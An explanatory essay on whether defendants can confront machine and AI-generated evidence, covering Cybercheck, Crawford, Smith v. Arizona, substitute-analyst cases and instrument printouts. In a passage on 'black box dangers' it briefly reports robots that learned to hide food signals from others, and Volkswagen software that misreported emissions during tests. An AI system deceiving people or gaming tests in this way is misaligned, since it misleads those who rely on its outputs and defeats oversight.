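# Can AI-generated reports be cross-examined? Confrontation rights and machine testimony

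## What cross-examination is for, and why a machine's report is a hard case

The Confrontation Clause of the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution gives anyone accused of a crime the right "to be confronted with the witnesses against him." In practice, this is mostly a right to cross-examination, in which the defendant's lawyer questions a prosecution witness in front of the jury after the witness has testified. The drafters had people in mind, but prosecutors now also rely on breath-testing machines, DNA software, location data and AI systems. None of these can take an oath or answer a question, and American courts are still working out what a defendant may demand instead.

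An investigation in Akron, Ohio, shows the difficulty. It had stalled until August 2022, when police received a three-page report from Global Intelligence, a little-known Canadian company. According to a press article reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the company sells police departments a system called Cybercheck. The system runs more than 700 algorithms over public data and, the company says, can place a person at a specific location and time based on the wireless networks their "cyber profile" has interacted with. The founder, Adam Mosher, has testified that the process is entirely automated. According to another article in the database, Mosher puts the system's accuracy above 90%, while defense lawyers object that its method is opaque and that no independent party has vetted it.

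A defense lawyer who wants to challenge a Cybercheck report that puts the client at the scene has no obvious witness to question. The detective only received the report. Mosher, Cybercheck's founder, can describe the product, but by Mosher's own account no person looked at the data and reached a conclusion. The Week's *Questions arise over the use of an AI crime-fighting tool* recounts that one attorney found weak points in Mosher's testimony, including claims to have testified in trials that never happened. Discrediting Mosher helps a defendant, but jurors would still not know how the algorithms arrived at a location.

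### What questioning a witness brings out

A declarant is a person who made a statement out of court. The statement is hearsay if a party offers it to prove that it is true. If a neighbor tells a police officer that John ran a red light, and the officer repeats this in court to show that John ran it, the neighbor is the declarant and the remark is hearsay. It would not be hearsay if the officer repeated it only to show that the neighbor was awake at the time. The Congressional Research Service's *Confrontation Clause Reshaped* gives the usual definition of hearsay, which excludes what a declarant says while testifying at the trial.

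The law is wary of hearsay because a human statement can mislead in four ways. The speaker may be insincere, or may use ambiguous words that the jury misunderstands. The speaker may also have perceived the event badly or remembered it wrongly. Cross-examination is the traditional way to test for these problems.

The tape recording at the center of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Crawford v. Washington* (2004) shows what is lost without cross-examination. In August 1999 Michael Crawford and his wife Sylvia went looking for Kenneth Lee, who had allegedly tried to rape her. They found Lee at his apartment, and Michael stabbed him. Detectives questioned Michael and Sylvia twice each. Michael claimed self-defense and thought Lee had pulled something out just before the stabbing, but was "not positive." Sylvia's account was arguably different, because she described Lee with his hands open and said she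 had seen nothing in them.

Sylvia did not testify, because Washington State's marital privilege generally bars one spouse from testifying without the other's consent. The prosecutor played her recorded statement to the jury instead and called it "damning evidence." The jury convicted Michael of assault.

A cross-examiner would have had plenty to ask Sylvia, but nobody can ask a tape follow-up questions. She was in custody and a possible suspect herself, and the police had told her that her release depended on how the investigation went, which gave her a reason to please them. She had told the detectives that she shut her eyes during part of the fight and was "in shock," so it was unclear how much she saw. Self-defense depended on the order of events, which was ambiguous because a detective's leading question had assumed it. Her memory was perhaps the smallest problem, since she was describing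 recent events, although Michael told the same detectives that he tends to "remember things wrong."

### From *Roberts* to *Crawford*

When the jury heard the tape, the governing test came from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ohio v. Roberts* (1980), which let a judge admit an unavailable witness's statement if it bore adequate "indicia of reliability." A statement met that standard if it fell within a firmly rooted exception to the hearsay rule or had "particularized guarantees of trustworthiness."

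The Washington courts disagreed when they applied this test to Sylvia's tape. The trial judge found the tape trustworthy because Sylvia was an eyewitness describing recent events, she supported her husband's story instead of shifting blame, and a "neutral" officer questioned her. An appeals court considered nine factors and found the tape untrustworthy. The state supreme court then reinstated the conviction, reasoning that the spouses' statements "interlocked" because both were equally vague about whether Lee had a weapon.

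The U.S. Supreme Court reversed. Seven of the nine justices voted to abandon the *Roberts* test, and the other two agreed only with the result. Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion relied heavily on history, especially the 1603 treason trial of Sir Walter Raleigh. The main evidence against Raleigh was an accusation by his alleged accomplice, Lord Cobham, which officials had taken down in private and then read to the jury. Raleigh argued that Cobham was lying to save himself and demanded that the judges call him. They refused, and sentenced Raleigh to death. Scalia noted that the prosecutors had defended the accusation with arguments a *Roberts* court might use, such as that Cobham had also incriminated himself and had no promise of a pardon. He reasoned that the founders must have objected to Raleigh being denied the chance to question Cobham, not just to how the judges weighed these factors.

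Scalia also made the practical argument that judges were finding statements reliable for opposite reasons. One court trusted a statement because it was "detailed," another because the incriminating part was "fleeting." Colorado's supreme court found one statement more reliable because the witness spoke immediately after the events, and another because two years had passed. One survey found that appellate courts had admitted accomplices' statements to the authorities in 25 of 70 cases, even after the Supreme Court had said that such statements were highly unlikely to pass the reliability test.

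So the Court replaced the test with a rule about procedure. Scalia conceded that the Clause aims to secure reliable evidence, but he wrote that the Constitution requires reliability to be established "by testing in the crucible of cross-examination." The prosecution may use an absent witness's testimonial statement only if the witness is unavailable and the defendant has had an earlier chance to cross-examine. This holds even if a judge thinks the statement is obviously true. Richard Friedman, a law professor whose work the majority cited, called the decision "a sharp about-face."

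The rule covers only testimonial statements, and much of the later litigation is about the meaning of "testimonial." A formal statement to government officers is testimonial, unlike a casual remark to an acquaintance. In 2004 the justices declined to define the term fully, but they said it must include police interrogations and earlier testimony, among other things. Under later decisions, a statement is testimonial if the speaker made it chiefly to serve as evidence. Stone recounts in *Smith v. Arizona* that the Court has extended the rule to forensic laboratory reports on that basis.

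Under the reasoning in *Crawford*, if a program's output were a testimonial statement, an excellent accuracy record would not excuse the prosecution from confrontation. But the only form of confrontation the opinion describes is cross-examination, which a program cannot undergo.

### How a machine's output goes wrong

Scalia remarked that Raleigh had been perfectly free to confront the people who read Cobham's confession in court. A lawyer who cross-examines a detective about a printout is in much the same position as Raleigh. In *Machine Testimony* (2017), Andrea Roth makes a similar complaint about experts who relay a machine's output on the stand, because the jury sees someone answering questions while the source of the information goes largely unexamined.

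Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, was the first to systematically analyze such evidence as something whose value depends on whether its source is credible. She uses the term "machine conveyances" because "assertion" in hearsay law implies a speaker who intends to assert something. The plainer term is "machine assertion," meaning an output of an instrument, program or AI system that a party offers as true. Much of the evidence that passes through machines falls outside this definition. An email carries its author's claim, and a laser that helps an examiner find fingerprints produces no claim.

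Roth argues that a machine's output can be false or misleading even though a machine does not forget and has no motive of its own to deceive a jury. The causes, which she calls "black box dangers," arise at several stages.

A machine's report can mislead because of how the machine was designed. Engineers at Volkswagen wrote software that made diesel cars report misleading emissions during pollution tests. Honest mistakes are more common. In Queensland, Australia, a "minor miscode" in DNA software altered the match statistics in several cases, though generally by no more than a factor of ten. A design can also include a judgment that the report doesn't reveal. Roth imagines an eyewitness who is "damn sure" about a suspect and who would explain, if asked, that this means about 80%. A jury that heard the phrase secondhand might take it to mean 99%. Software can hide a similar threshold. Gless's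 *AI Based Evidence in Criminal Trials* describes a Swiss prosecution that relied on data from a car's drowsiness detector to show that the driver had been unfit to drive. The detector issues a warning when measures such as steering, body tension and eyelid movements cross a threshold that a programmer chose, and a court that sees only the warning doesn't learn what that threshold was.

Other errors arise when a system learns its own rules from examples. In one experiment that Roth cites, robots with the goal of finding food came to suppress signals that would have led other robots to it, though nobody had programmed them to deceive. A more mundane error seems more likely in a courtroom. Roth imagines a surveillance system, trained on 300 street encounters that police had categorized, that learns to treat three handshakes in a row as a drug deal. The rule may fit all 300 examples and still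 mistake friends shaking hands for drug dealers.

A machine's report can also be wrong because of its input. A breath-testing machine is supposed to measure air from deep in the lungs. If the officer does not wait long enough after a suspect vomits, the machine will pick up alcohol left in the mouth and may overstate the suspect's blood alcohol. Machines also malfunction. An expert in a Minnesota case testified that a shift in voltage could make a breath tester inaccurate, and that its source code, the human-readable instructions of the program, had no means of detecting or reporting the change. Finally, a working machine can mislead because someone used it in the wrong place. A thermometer in front of an air-conditioning duct correctly measures the air around it but gives a bad estimate of the room's temperature. A person standing by the duct who says "it's cold" can mislead in much the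 same way, but a lawyer could ask that person where he was standing.

Cross-examination works better for some of these problems than for others. If the mistake is in the input or the use of the machine, a lawyer can usually question someone about it, for example by asking the officer how long he waited before the breath test. There is no such witness for a coding error, a badly learned rule or an undetected voltage change. The officer does not know about the fault, and the printout looks the same with or without it.

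Roth argues that the programmer is not the real declarant behind a machine's report. Whoever wrote the breath tester's code did not observe this driver, and programmers often cannot predict what a complex program will do. She compares the programmer to an expert witness's PhD advisor, who shaped the expert's opinions without becoming their author. Jurors may still need to hear from the programmer to judge the machine, but that is a separate reason for calling the programmer to testify.

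Scholars disagree about how much courtroom questioning is worth here. The evidence scholars Cheng and Nunn want opponents to be able to scrutinize standardized processes directly, and consider courtroom safeguards a waste of time for evidence those processes produce. *Beyond Cross-Examination*, a reply to them, supports direct scrutiny but argues that courtroom safeguards are also of some use. The reply seems right about breath tests, because the operator matters so much. Cybercheck, which its founder says has no operator, is a better example for Cheng and Nunn. The Week reports that in one Akron murder case, a forensics company that reviewed the evidence told the court that the system had produced two identical reports with different dates. A reviewer can find that by comparing documents, but questioning a detective who had seen only one of the reports could not have revealed it.

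### Three separate controls on evidence

Confrontation is only one of the ways American law controls this kind of evidence, and it is easy to confuse with the hearsay rules and reliability screening.

Only the defendant in a criminal case can invoke the Confrontation Clause. It applies to testimonial statements, and since *Crawford*, courts applying it do not judge whether those statements are reliable.

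The hearsay rules are ordinary evidence law. Either side can use them in civil and criminal trials, and they cover casual statements as well as formal ones. They have many exceptions, including one for business records.

Reliability screening applies mainly to expert and scientific evidence. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires a party offering expert testimony to show that the data and methods behind it are reliable and that the methods were reliably applied to the case. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Daubert* (1993), the judge must decide whether the underlying method is scientifically valid. Some states still use the older *Frye* test (1923), under which the method must have gained general acceptance in its field. Because screening depends heavily on the judge's own understanding, the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) tells judges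 that they must understand how AI works.

Evidence that passes one of these controls can still fail another. Sylvia Crawford's tape was admitted under the hearsay exception for statements that expose the speaker to criminal liability, because she had acknowledged leading her husband to Lee's apartment, but it violated the Confrontation Clause. The U.S. Supreme Court had already held in *Idaho v. Wright* (1990), under the *Roberts* test, that satisfying a hearsay exception does not by itself satisfy the Clause. Conversely, an overheard offhand remark may be inadmissible hearsay without raising any confrontation problem. Showing that a laboratory method meets the *Daubert* standard does not relieve the prosecution of producing the analyst whose testimonial report it wants to use.

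Machine assertions tend to fall outside all three. Modern evidence codes define hearsay as something only a person can produce. Roth suspects the drafters were worried about bloodhounds, whose tracking would have become inadmissible if dogs counted as declarants. If a court sees no person's statement in a machine's output, it has no hearsay to exclude, and usually no testimonial statement either. If a human analyst at Global Intelligence had studied the data and written the same three pages for the Akron police, a defendant could have insisted on questioning that analyst.

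That leaves reliability screening as the main safeguard, and Roth doubts that it is adequate. Judges generally admit a machine's output if its principles are sound and validation studies, which test a system on samples whose true answer is known, show a low error rate. But researchers often run those studies under ideal conditions, while investigators use the software for degraded and complicated samples that human analysts cannot interpret. Roth's later essay *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law* argues that opponents have too few ways to challenge machine output, information from animals, and the statements of absent declarants. Some machine output may avoid reliability screening altogether, because *Daubert* and Rule 702 govern expert testimony. *AI Takes the Stand*, a law firm's article, warns that a party can sometimes introduce AI output without an expert, on little more than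 a written certification that the system is generally accurate.

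## Smith v. Arizona and the absent laboratory analyst

A defendant's right to question a human analyst rests on a line of Supreme Court cases about crime laboratories that began five years after *Crawford*. Since then, some prosecutors have called a substitute analyst to testify about tests that someone else carried out. The substitute can take an oath and answer questions, but did not see the tests. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Court considered how much of an absent analyst's work a substitute may pass on to the jury.

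### Three earlier laboratory cases

In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), a drug case, prosecutors gave the jury "certificates of analysis" stating that a seized substance was cocaine, without calling the analysts who had signed them. The Court ruled 5–4 for the defendant. The certificates served the same purpose as live testimony from the analysts, so they were testimonial, and the prosecution was using them to prove what they asserted. Massachusetts argued that "neutral, scientific testing" deserved its own rule. The majority answered that people can manipulate or botch laboratory tests. A lawyer could usefully ask which tests the analysts had run, whether those tests carried a risk of error, and whether the analysts had the skill to interpret the results.

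*Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011) concerned a blood-alcohol test in a drunk-driving case. The analyst who ran the test was on unpaid leave by the time of the trial, so the state called a similarly qualified colleague who knew how the test worked. The Court again ruled for the defendant, five to four. The colleague could not tell the jury what the first analyst had seen or done during this test. Questioning the colleague also could not expose the first analyst's mistakes or lies, or reveal whether the leave had anything to do with misconduct.

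In both cases the jury received the absent analyst's written findings as evidence. *Williams v. Illinois* (2012) was harder because the witness had reached her own conclusion. Police had sent swabs from a rape victim to a private laboratory, which sent back a DNA profile. Sandra Lambatos, a state analyst, searched a police database and found that the profile matched Sandy Williams. At trial Lambatos repeatedly described the DNA as "found in" the victim's swabs, although she had no first-hand knowledge of how the private laboratory had produced the profile, or even whether it came from those swabs.

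The justices could not agree on a reason for the decision. Four of them thought the laboratory's finding was not hearsay because Lambatos had mentioned it only to explain her own opinion. The other five rejected that argument, but one of them, Justice Clarence Thomas, voted to uphold the conviction because he thought the laboratory's report was too informal to be testimonial. So Williams lost even though a majority had rejected the Illinois court's reasoning. Courts then had to guess which opinion to follow. Those in Maine and Tennessee accepted the four justices' argument, while those in California and Maryland rejected it.

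### Rast's tests and Longoni's testimony

The Court considered the same argument again in Smith v. Arizona. In December 2019, officers searching a property in Yuma County found Jason Smith in a shed with a large quantity of what looked like drugs. The state sent the items to its crime laboratory. The request form named Smith, listed the charges and noted that a trial date had been set.

Elizabeth Rast, an analyst at the laboratory, discussed with prosecutors which items needed testing and then examined eight of them. She typed notes on each item, recording its weight, the tests she ran, the results and her conclusion. She also noted whether she had first run a "blank," a check that the equipment was not contaminated. She then signed a two-page report that listed four items as methamphetamine, three as marijuana and one as cannabis.

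Rast left the laboratory before the trial for unexplained reasons. Three weeks before it began, prosecutors replaced her with Greggory Longoni, another analyst there who had no previous connection to the case. They told the court that Longoni would give "an independent opinion on the drug testing performed by Elizabeth Rast" and was expected to reach the same conclusion.

The prosecutor handed Longoni Rast's notes and asked him about four of the items. For Item 26, Longoni testified that the laboratory's policies had been followed and that the item had been tested by microscopic examination and a chemical color test. When asked whether there had been a blank, he answered, "According to the notes, yes." The prosecutor then asked whether he could form an independent opinion of what Item 26 was, and Longoni said that it was a usable quantity of marijuana. His testimony on the other three items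 followed the same pattern.

Smith's lawyer could make Longoni admit that he had not been there. But Longoni knew Rast's work only from her notes, so only Rast could say whether she had run the blank or might have mixed up two samples.

The jury convicted Smith, and the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the convictions. It reasoned that Longoni was the witness against Smith, that Smith had been free to question him, and that Rast's notes served only to show the basis of Longoni's opinion. The court added that Smith could have called Rast as a witness. Arizona did not defend that point before the Supreme Court, which had already held in *Melendez-Diaz* that the Clause requires the prosecution, not the defendant, to produce the prosecution's witnesses.

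### Why the notes came in for their truth

All nine justices voted to set aside the Arizona court's judgment, and seven agreed on the central reasoning in Justice Elena Kagan's opinion. The Confrontation Clause covers only statements that are both testimonial and hearsay. If Rast's notes had some use at trial that did not depend on their truth, they were not hearsay and Smith had no claim.

Kagan used a murder case, *Tennessee v. Street* (1985), to illustrate such a use. Street claimed that a sheriff had read him an accomplice's confession and forced him to repeat it. The prosecution then presented the accomplice's confession so that jurors could see how much it differed from Street's. They could make that comparison whether or not the accomplice's confession was true.

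Rast's notes had no comparable use. Longoni could conclude that Item 26 was marijuana only if Rast had tested it by the methods she recorded and got the results she recorded. He knew about the testing only from her notes. If she had made it up, his opinion would have been worthless. The jurors could not judge his opinion without deciding whether to believe the facts it relied on. Kagan concluded that when an expert passes on a statement that supports the expert's opinion only if it is true, the prosecution is offering the statement for its truth, even if the statement is called "basis" evidence.

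Arizona pointed out that its evidence rules allowed experts to disclose such material for the limited purpose of explaining an opinion. Kagan replied that a state's evidence rules do not determine the scope of a constitutional right. She also thought that Arizona's position would largely undo the earlier cases, because a prosecutor could get any laboratory report before a jury by giving it to an analyst who had not done the testing and asking for an independent opinion.

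A substitute analyst can still be a useful witness. Longoni knew the laboratory and could describe its usual procedures and how it kept track of evidence. He could also have answered a hypothetical question, such as what a substance would be if tests on it had produced certain results. The prosecution would then have to prove separately that the substance in Smith's case had produced those results.

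Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, agreed that Smith should win but called the majority's reasoning a "needless, unwarranted, and crippling wound on modern evidence law." Courts once made experts testify through hypothetical questions, a practice that lawyers and judges came to hate and that the federal rules stopped requiring more than 50 years ago. Alito thought Longoni could have disclosed what Rast wrote, as long as he did not vouch for it. The judge could then have told jurors to use the information only to decide how much weight Longoni's opinion deserved. In Alito's view, Longoni went wrong by stating as fact that Rast had run the tests and followed the laboratory's policies.

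Alito is right that experts in every field depend on work they have not checked. But the proposed jury instruction seems almost impossible to follow in a case like this one, where the opinion is only as reliable as the notes. Kagan also limited the ruling's effect on ordinary expert testimony. The books, surveys and scientific studies that most experts use were not written as evidence for a trial, so they are not testimonial and the Confrontation Clause does not apply to them.

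### Whether Rast's notes were testimonial

Smith still had not established a violation of his rights, because the Court did not decide whether Rast's notes were testimonial. The Arizona courts had never ruled on that question, and Smith argued that the state had waited too long to raise it. The justices sent the case back.

Most of the justices would use the "primary purpose" test to decide whether a statement is testimonial. Under that test, courts consider the main reason someone made the statement, given all the circumstances. In *Davis v. Washington* (2006), the Court held that answers to police questions are testimonial if the main purpose of the questioning is to establish past events that may matter in a later prosecution. The answers are not testimonial if the main purpose is to deal with an ongoing emergency, even if a prosecutor later finds them useful.

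Laboratory records are hard to classify under this test because analysts write them for several reasons. Kagan noted that some records exist mainly to satisfy an accreditation body or to let supervisors check quality, and that some notes are only reminders to the analyst. None of these would be testimonial. She told the Arizona court to first determine which documents Longoni had relayed. The state said he had used only the notes, while Smith said he had also used the signed report.

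The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case argues that the notes were testimonial too, since Rast would never have written them without the prosecution. That seems right on these facts, because she was answering a request that named the defendant and mentioned his trial. The question would be harder if a laboratory kept the same kind of notes on every sample, partly for its accreditors and partly for the courts. A judge would have to decide which purpose was primary, and the answer could determine whether the defendant gets to question the analyst who wrote them.

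Two members of the majority declined to join this part of the opinion. Thomas would apply the Clause only to formal statements such as affidavits, depositions and confessions. Under that approach, Rast's signed report would be more likely to fall under the Clause than her notes. Justice Neil Gorsuch doubted that the primary purpose test has any basis in the Constitution's text. He asked whose purpose matters (the analyst's, the government's, or the one an outside observer would infer) and how a judge should pick the primary purpose out of several. Gorsuch and Alito both questioned the current test in statements in *Franklin v. New York* (2025).

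### Relying on a report without disclosing it

Longoni might instead have testified, without mentioning Rast's notes to the jury, that he had reviewed the laboratory's file and that, in his opinion, Item 26 was marijuana. *Smith* does not make clear whether this would be allowed. Kagan wrote throughout about an expert who "conveys" or "relays" an absent analyst's statements, and here the expert would not repeat them to the jury.

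It matters a great deal in federal courts whether *Smith* bars prosecution experts from relying on an absent analyst's statements or only from disclosing them. Rule 703 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets experts base an opinion on inadmissible material if other experts in the field would reasonably rely on it. The side calling the expert can reveal that material to the jury only if its value in helping the jury assess the opinion substantially outweighs the risk of prejudice. If *Smith* forbids only disclosure, federal practice will hardly change. If it also forbids reliance, prosecutors cannot constitutionally do some of what Rule 703 permits.

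Before *Smith*, federal appeals courts often allowed silent reliance. Liesa Richter, a law professor who advises the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, surveys the cases in the committee's *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). In one of them, *United States v. Turner* (2013), an expert identified drugs from a colleague's data. The court found no violation because the prosecution had not put the colleague's notes or results into evidence. Richter also lists cases that have little to do with laboratories. Courts let police experts use interviews with informants and former members to explain how a gang operates, provided that the experts drew their own conclusions and did not repeat what any one person had told them. A ban on such reliance would put much of that testimony in doubt.

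Richter found 88 decisions citing *Smith* in a six-month period, and courts disagree about reliance. Judge Jesse Furman, the committee's chair, writes in his *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that most courts appear to read *Smith* as forbidding it.

Massachusetts is on that side. Its rule on expert testimony was already stricter than the federal one because it required the underlying facts to be at least admissible, but the state's highest court held that the rule "no longer comports with the right of confrontation," Furman told the committee. In *Commonwealth v. Lujan* (2025), an analyst named Waite testified that swabs had tested positive for semenogelin, a protein found in semen, though a colleague had run the test. A Massachusetts appeals court compared the case to *Commonwealth v. Gordon* (2025) and found a violation because Waite could give that opinion only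 by accepting the colleague's notes as true. It did not matter how much of the notes the jury had heard. Law360's *Manslaughter Verdict Vacated Over DNA Analysts' Testimony* reports that the state's intermediate appeals court threw out a 2023 manslaughter conviction because the prosecution had relied on substitute DNA analysts.

A Texas appeals court took the other view in *Davis v. State* (2025). The defendant objected that the state's expert had used notes written by the people who tested his blood. The court answered that the expert never testified to the notes' contents. *Crawford* restricts the admission of statements, and nobody had tried to admit these, so there was nothing to exclude. Nevada's supreme court also wrote that *Smith* concerns the basis of an expert's opinion, not the opinion itself. But it found that the pathologist in the Nevada case had not depended on the truth of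 the original autopsy report, so it may not have settled the question.

The Texas argument fits the words of *Crawford* and *Smith* better than it fits the reasons behind them. Longoni's opinion would have depended just as much on Rast's honesty and skill if he had not mentioned her. Silence might even leave the defendant worse off, because jurors would hear a confident conclusion with no hint that it came from someone else's work, and the defense lawyer would have to bring up the notes to expose this.

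The committee considered adding a sentence to Rule 703 to warn that experts in criminal cases may not rely on or disclose inadmissible material if this would violate the defendant's constitutional rights. The draft deliberately took no position on when that happens. Rule-makers had responded to an earlier confrontation ruling, *Melendez-Diaz*, by amending a hearsay exception for certificates stating that a public record does not exist. That amendment gave courts a procedure to follow, under which a defendant could demand to question the person who had searched for the record. The new sentence would only have pointed to an unsettled question. In May 2026 the committee put the proposal aside to wait for the Supreme Court.

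### When several people do the work

Rast did all the testing herself, so it was easy to say whom Smith should have been able to question. Many laboratories divide the work. In *Davis*, one person put the defendant's blood into a clean tube and another performed the chemical extraction. The machine ran overnight, a third person pulled the data from it, and a fourth checked the third person's review. Anderson, the expert who testified, then looked over the data and the electronic notes and wrote the final report. He had done none of the hands-on work and agreed that he could not have given an opinion without the people who had.

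A strict reading of *Smith* might require several of these people to come to court, perhaps years later, for one blood test. But if only the author of the final report has to appear, a laboratory can choose whom defendants question by choosing who writes the report. The Texas court accepted Anderson because he had analyzed the data independently and the prosecution had offered only his own report. Anderson could defend his interpretation of the data, but he could not say whether the right blood had gone into the tube, and the defendant had no other witness who could.

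A Washington appeals court was stricter in *State v. Dodson* (2026). It found a violation even though Andrew Gingras had reviewed the case at the time of the original testing, run some of the tests himself and written the final report. The court ruled this way because another toxicologist had done most of the testing and Gingras had relied on her written confirmation that she followed the standard protocol.

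Two North Carolina rulings show that the outcome can depend on how a court describes the laboratory work. In *State v. Creighton* (2025), the state's court of appeals found a violation when a substitute relied on an absent analyst's statements in a blood-alcohol report. In *State v. Robinson* (2026), the same court allowed an expert to interpret drug tests that other chemists had run, reasoning that the data came from a machine and that the chemists had exercised no judgment. Richter agrees that a machine's raw output is not hearsay, but she points out that such an expert still has to take the chemists' word that they handled the samples and ran the tests properly.

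Winning this argument does not always help the defendant. The court in *Creighton* upheld the conviction because it found the error harmless, meaning that the result would have been the same without it. A Louisiana court did the same in a 2026 case where one pathologist presented another's autopsy findings.

The Supreme Court has received several requests to settle the matter. One comes from Jeffrey Busby, whom a Mississippi jury convicted of selling 2.84 grams of methamphetamine to an informant. The state's witness, Charlotte Cothern, had co-signed the laboratory report as "technical reviewer" but had not tested the substance or even seen it. Mississippi's supreme court upheld the conviction in 2025, reasoning that Cothern had been "actively involved in the production of the report" and knew the analysis intimately. Three of its justices disagreed with this reasoning, though they thought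 the error harmless. They listed facts Cothern could have learned only from the absent analyst, including the weight of the drugs and that a chemical test had turned blue.

Busby's petition, *Busby v. Mississippi* (2026), argues that *Smith* rules out testimony from technical reviewers and that multiple lower courts have already stopped allowing it. Mississippi filed its *Brief in Response to Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) in May, and Busby's lawyers answered with the *Petitioner's Reply Brief* (2026) in June.

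The defense can usefully ask a reviewer like Cothern why the recorded results point to methamphetamine, and she may have to admit that a step is missing from the file. But she is unlikely to notice if the analyst recorded a test that never took place, because a careful forgery would look the same to her as an honest record. A laboratory could avoid the problem by having an available analyst repeat the test, if enough of the sample is left.

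That remedy is much less practical for autopsies. Stacy Ferraro, a Mississippi public defender, has asked the Court in *Damian Buck v. State of Mississippi* (2026) and *David Swims v. State of Mississippi* (2026) whether a state may present autopsy results through a pathologist who neither performed nor watched the autopsy. Years can pass between a death and a trial. By then, the original pathologist may have died or be impossible to find, and it may be too late to examine the body again. In such a case, a strict rule could deprive the prosecution of evidence it cannot replace.

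## Instrument printouts and the rule that machines make no statements

Prosecutors who cannot produce the original analyst sometimes argue that they do not need to, because the incriminating statement came from an instrument. Courts had accepted this argument long before *Smith*, and some have relied on it more heavily since. A leading example is *United States v. Washington* (2007), in which the Fourth Circuit considered a blood test.

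At 3:30 a.m. on January 3, 2004, a US Park Police officer saw Dwonne Washington driving at about 30 miles per hour on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, where the limit was 55. Washington did not stop for the siren, so a second officer blocked the road. Washington stared straight ahead and would not give his name, and the first officer noticed a strong smell of the drug PCP. Washington agreed to give a blood sample, which the police sent to a military laboratory.

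Three technicians at the laboratory tested the blood with a gas chromatograph, which separates a mixture into its components. The equipment printed about 20 pages of graphs and data. Barry Levine, the laboratory's director, had not seen the blood or run any of the tests, but he read the printouts and reported that the sample contained alcohol and PCP. At trial he presented the results himself and said they were consistent with Washington's behavior. A magistrate judge, sitting without a jury, found Washington guilty and sentenced him to 60 days in prison.

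None of the three technicians testified.

### Why the majority saw no human statement

Washington argued on appeal that Levine had relayed the technicians' statements, so the prosecution should have called them as witnesses. Two of the three judges disagreed. Judge Niemeyer wrote for the majority that the statement that the blood contained PCP could not have come from the technicians, because nobody can see PCP by looking at a blood sample. If Washington's lawyer had questioned them about it, they could only have pointed to the printouts that Levine already had.

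Niemeyer concluded that the raw data were the machines' "statements," but that machines do not make statements in the legal sense. The Federal Rules of Evidence define a statement as a person's assertion and a declarant as the person who made it. The printouts had no declarant, so they were not hearsay, and the Confrontation Clause did not apply to them. Niemeyer wrote that a telephone transmits what its user says, whereas a chromatograph produces information about the blood that its operator doesn't have.

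He also argued, less convincingly, that the printouts would not be testimonial even if they were statements, because they described the present condition of the blood and the machine could not distinguish a police sample from a hospital one. But as Judge Michael pointed out in dissent, the police ordered the test to prove what had been in Washington's blood while he was driving. Two years later, the Supreme Court held in *Melendez-Diaz* that drug certificates were testimonial, although they too described what a substance was when analysts tested it.

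The majority relied on authentication to address machine error. Authentication requires a party to produce evidence that an item is what the party claims it is. For machine output, a party can do this by describing the process and showing that it gives accurate results. Niemeyer said that the prosecution might have to show that the machine was reliable and correctly calibrated, and that the blood in it was the defendant's. Washington had not contested any of this at his trial. Niemeyer added that a defendant could subpoena technicians to question them about their work. Since *Melendez-Diaz*, however, a defendant's power to call a witness has not excused the prosecution from producing the author of a testimonial statement.

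Other courts reasoned similarly. In *United States v. Moon* (2008), the Seventh Circuit asked, "how could one cross-examine a gas chromatograph?" *Rise of the Machines* (Sites, 2014) describes similar treatment of scales, breath-testing machines and mass spectrometers, which identify chemicals. *Artificial Intelligence in the Courtroom* (Maddox, 2024) calls the resulting rule a broad "machine-generated data" exception to the Confrontation Clause.

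### What people contribute to a printout

Michael thought the test results were the technicians' statements because the machine could not have produced them alone. A technician had to calibrate it, draw the right amount of blood, insert the blood without contaminating it, and monitor the test. The technician then reviewed and annotated the results and signed the report. Michael would have treated computer output as nobody's statement only if a computer generated it without human assistance, as when a fax machine adds transmission details to a page. At trial, the prosecution had conceded that the results were hearsay but argued that they fell under the business records exception.

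Michael's rule seems too broad. Someone has to put an object on a scale, but that does not make the weight on the display that person's assertion. The majority's argument has a different weakness. It runs as follows:

1. Only a person can make a statement.
2. Hearsay law and the Confrontation Clause apply only to statements.
3. The printout came from a machine, so neither applies to it.

The first two steps follow from legal definitions. The third treats everything on the printout as a single assertion by the machine. To convict Washington on this evidence, the judge had to believe that the chromatograph had detected PCP in a sample, that the sample was Washington's blood, and that the technicians had prepared it properly. The chromatograph could provide evidence only of the first of these.

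The printouts contained both kinds of information. The heading on each page listed the operator, the sample's identification and its dilution factor, which is how much someone had thinned the sample. A chromatograph cannot detect whose blood it is testing, so a person must have supplied the identification at some point. A mistake in the dilution factor could also change the result. If a technician thinned the blood tenfold but recorded fivefold, a calculation using that figure would give half the true concentration.

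Jason Smith's lawyers drew this distinction in their Supreme Court brief, which the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court quotes in *Commonwealth vs. Elana Gordon* (2025). They accepted that the graphs attached to Rast's notes were not statements, but argued that her notations on them, identifying the samples she had tested, were.

The Massachusetts court also quotes a chemistry textbook's statement that sampling and sample preparation are usually the major sources of error in gas chromatography. Michael gave the example of a West Virginia forensic scientist who falsified hundreds of tests between 1979 and 1989. A dishonest technician who puts in the wrong sample can produce evidence against the wrong person even if the machine works perfectly.

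Calibration is harder to fit into confrontation law. A breath-testing machine's readings depend on the technician who calibrated it, and one mistake could affect every driver tested until someone corrects it. Yet the Massachusetts court held in *Commonwealth v. Zeininger* (2011) that calibration records for these machines are not testimonial, because the technician has no particular prosecution in mind. That follows from the primary purpose test, but it is odd that a defendant may be able to question a blood analyst whose error would affect one case, yet has no constitutional right to question a technician whose error could affect many.

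Programmers are even further removed. The Minnesota breath tester's code would have failed to detect a voltage shift no matter who operated the machine. If Michael's view had prevailed, Washington could have questioned the laboratory technicians, but they probably could not have explained how the chromatograph's software turned a signal into a concentration. To find an error in that software, a defendant needs access to it or independent tests of it.

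Authentication could cover all of these problems, but it often requires little proof. The Harvard Law Review's *Machines Need Not Testify* explains that the prosecution needs only enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what the prosecution says it is. Gaps in the record of who handled a sample usually affect the weight of the evidence, not whether the jury hears it. Reports from government laboratories are often self-authenticating, meaning a court can admit them without outside evidence of where they came from.

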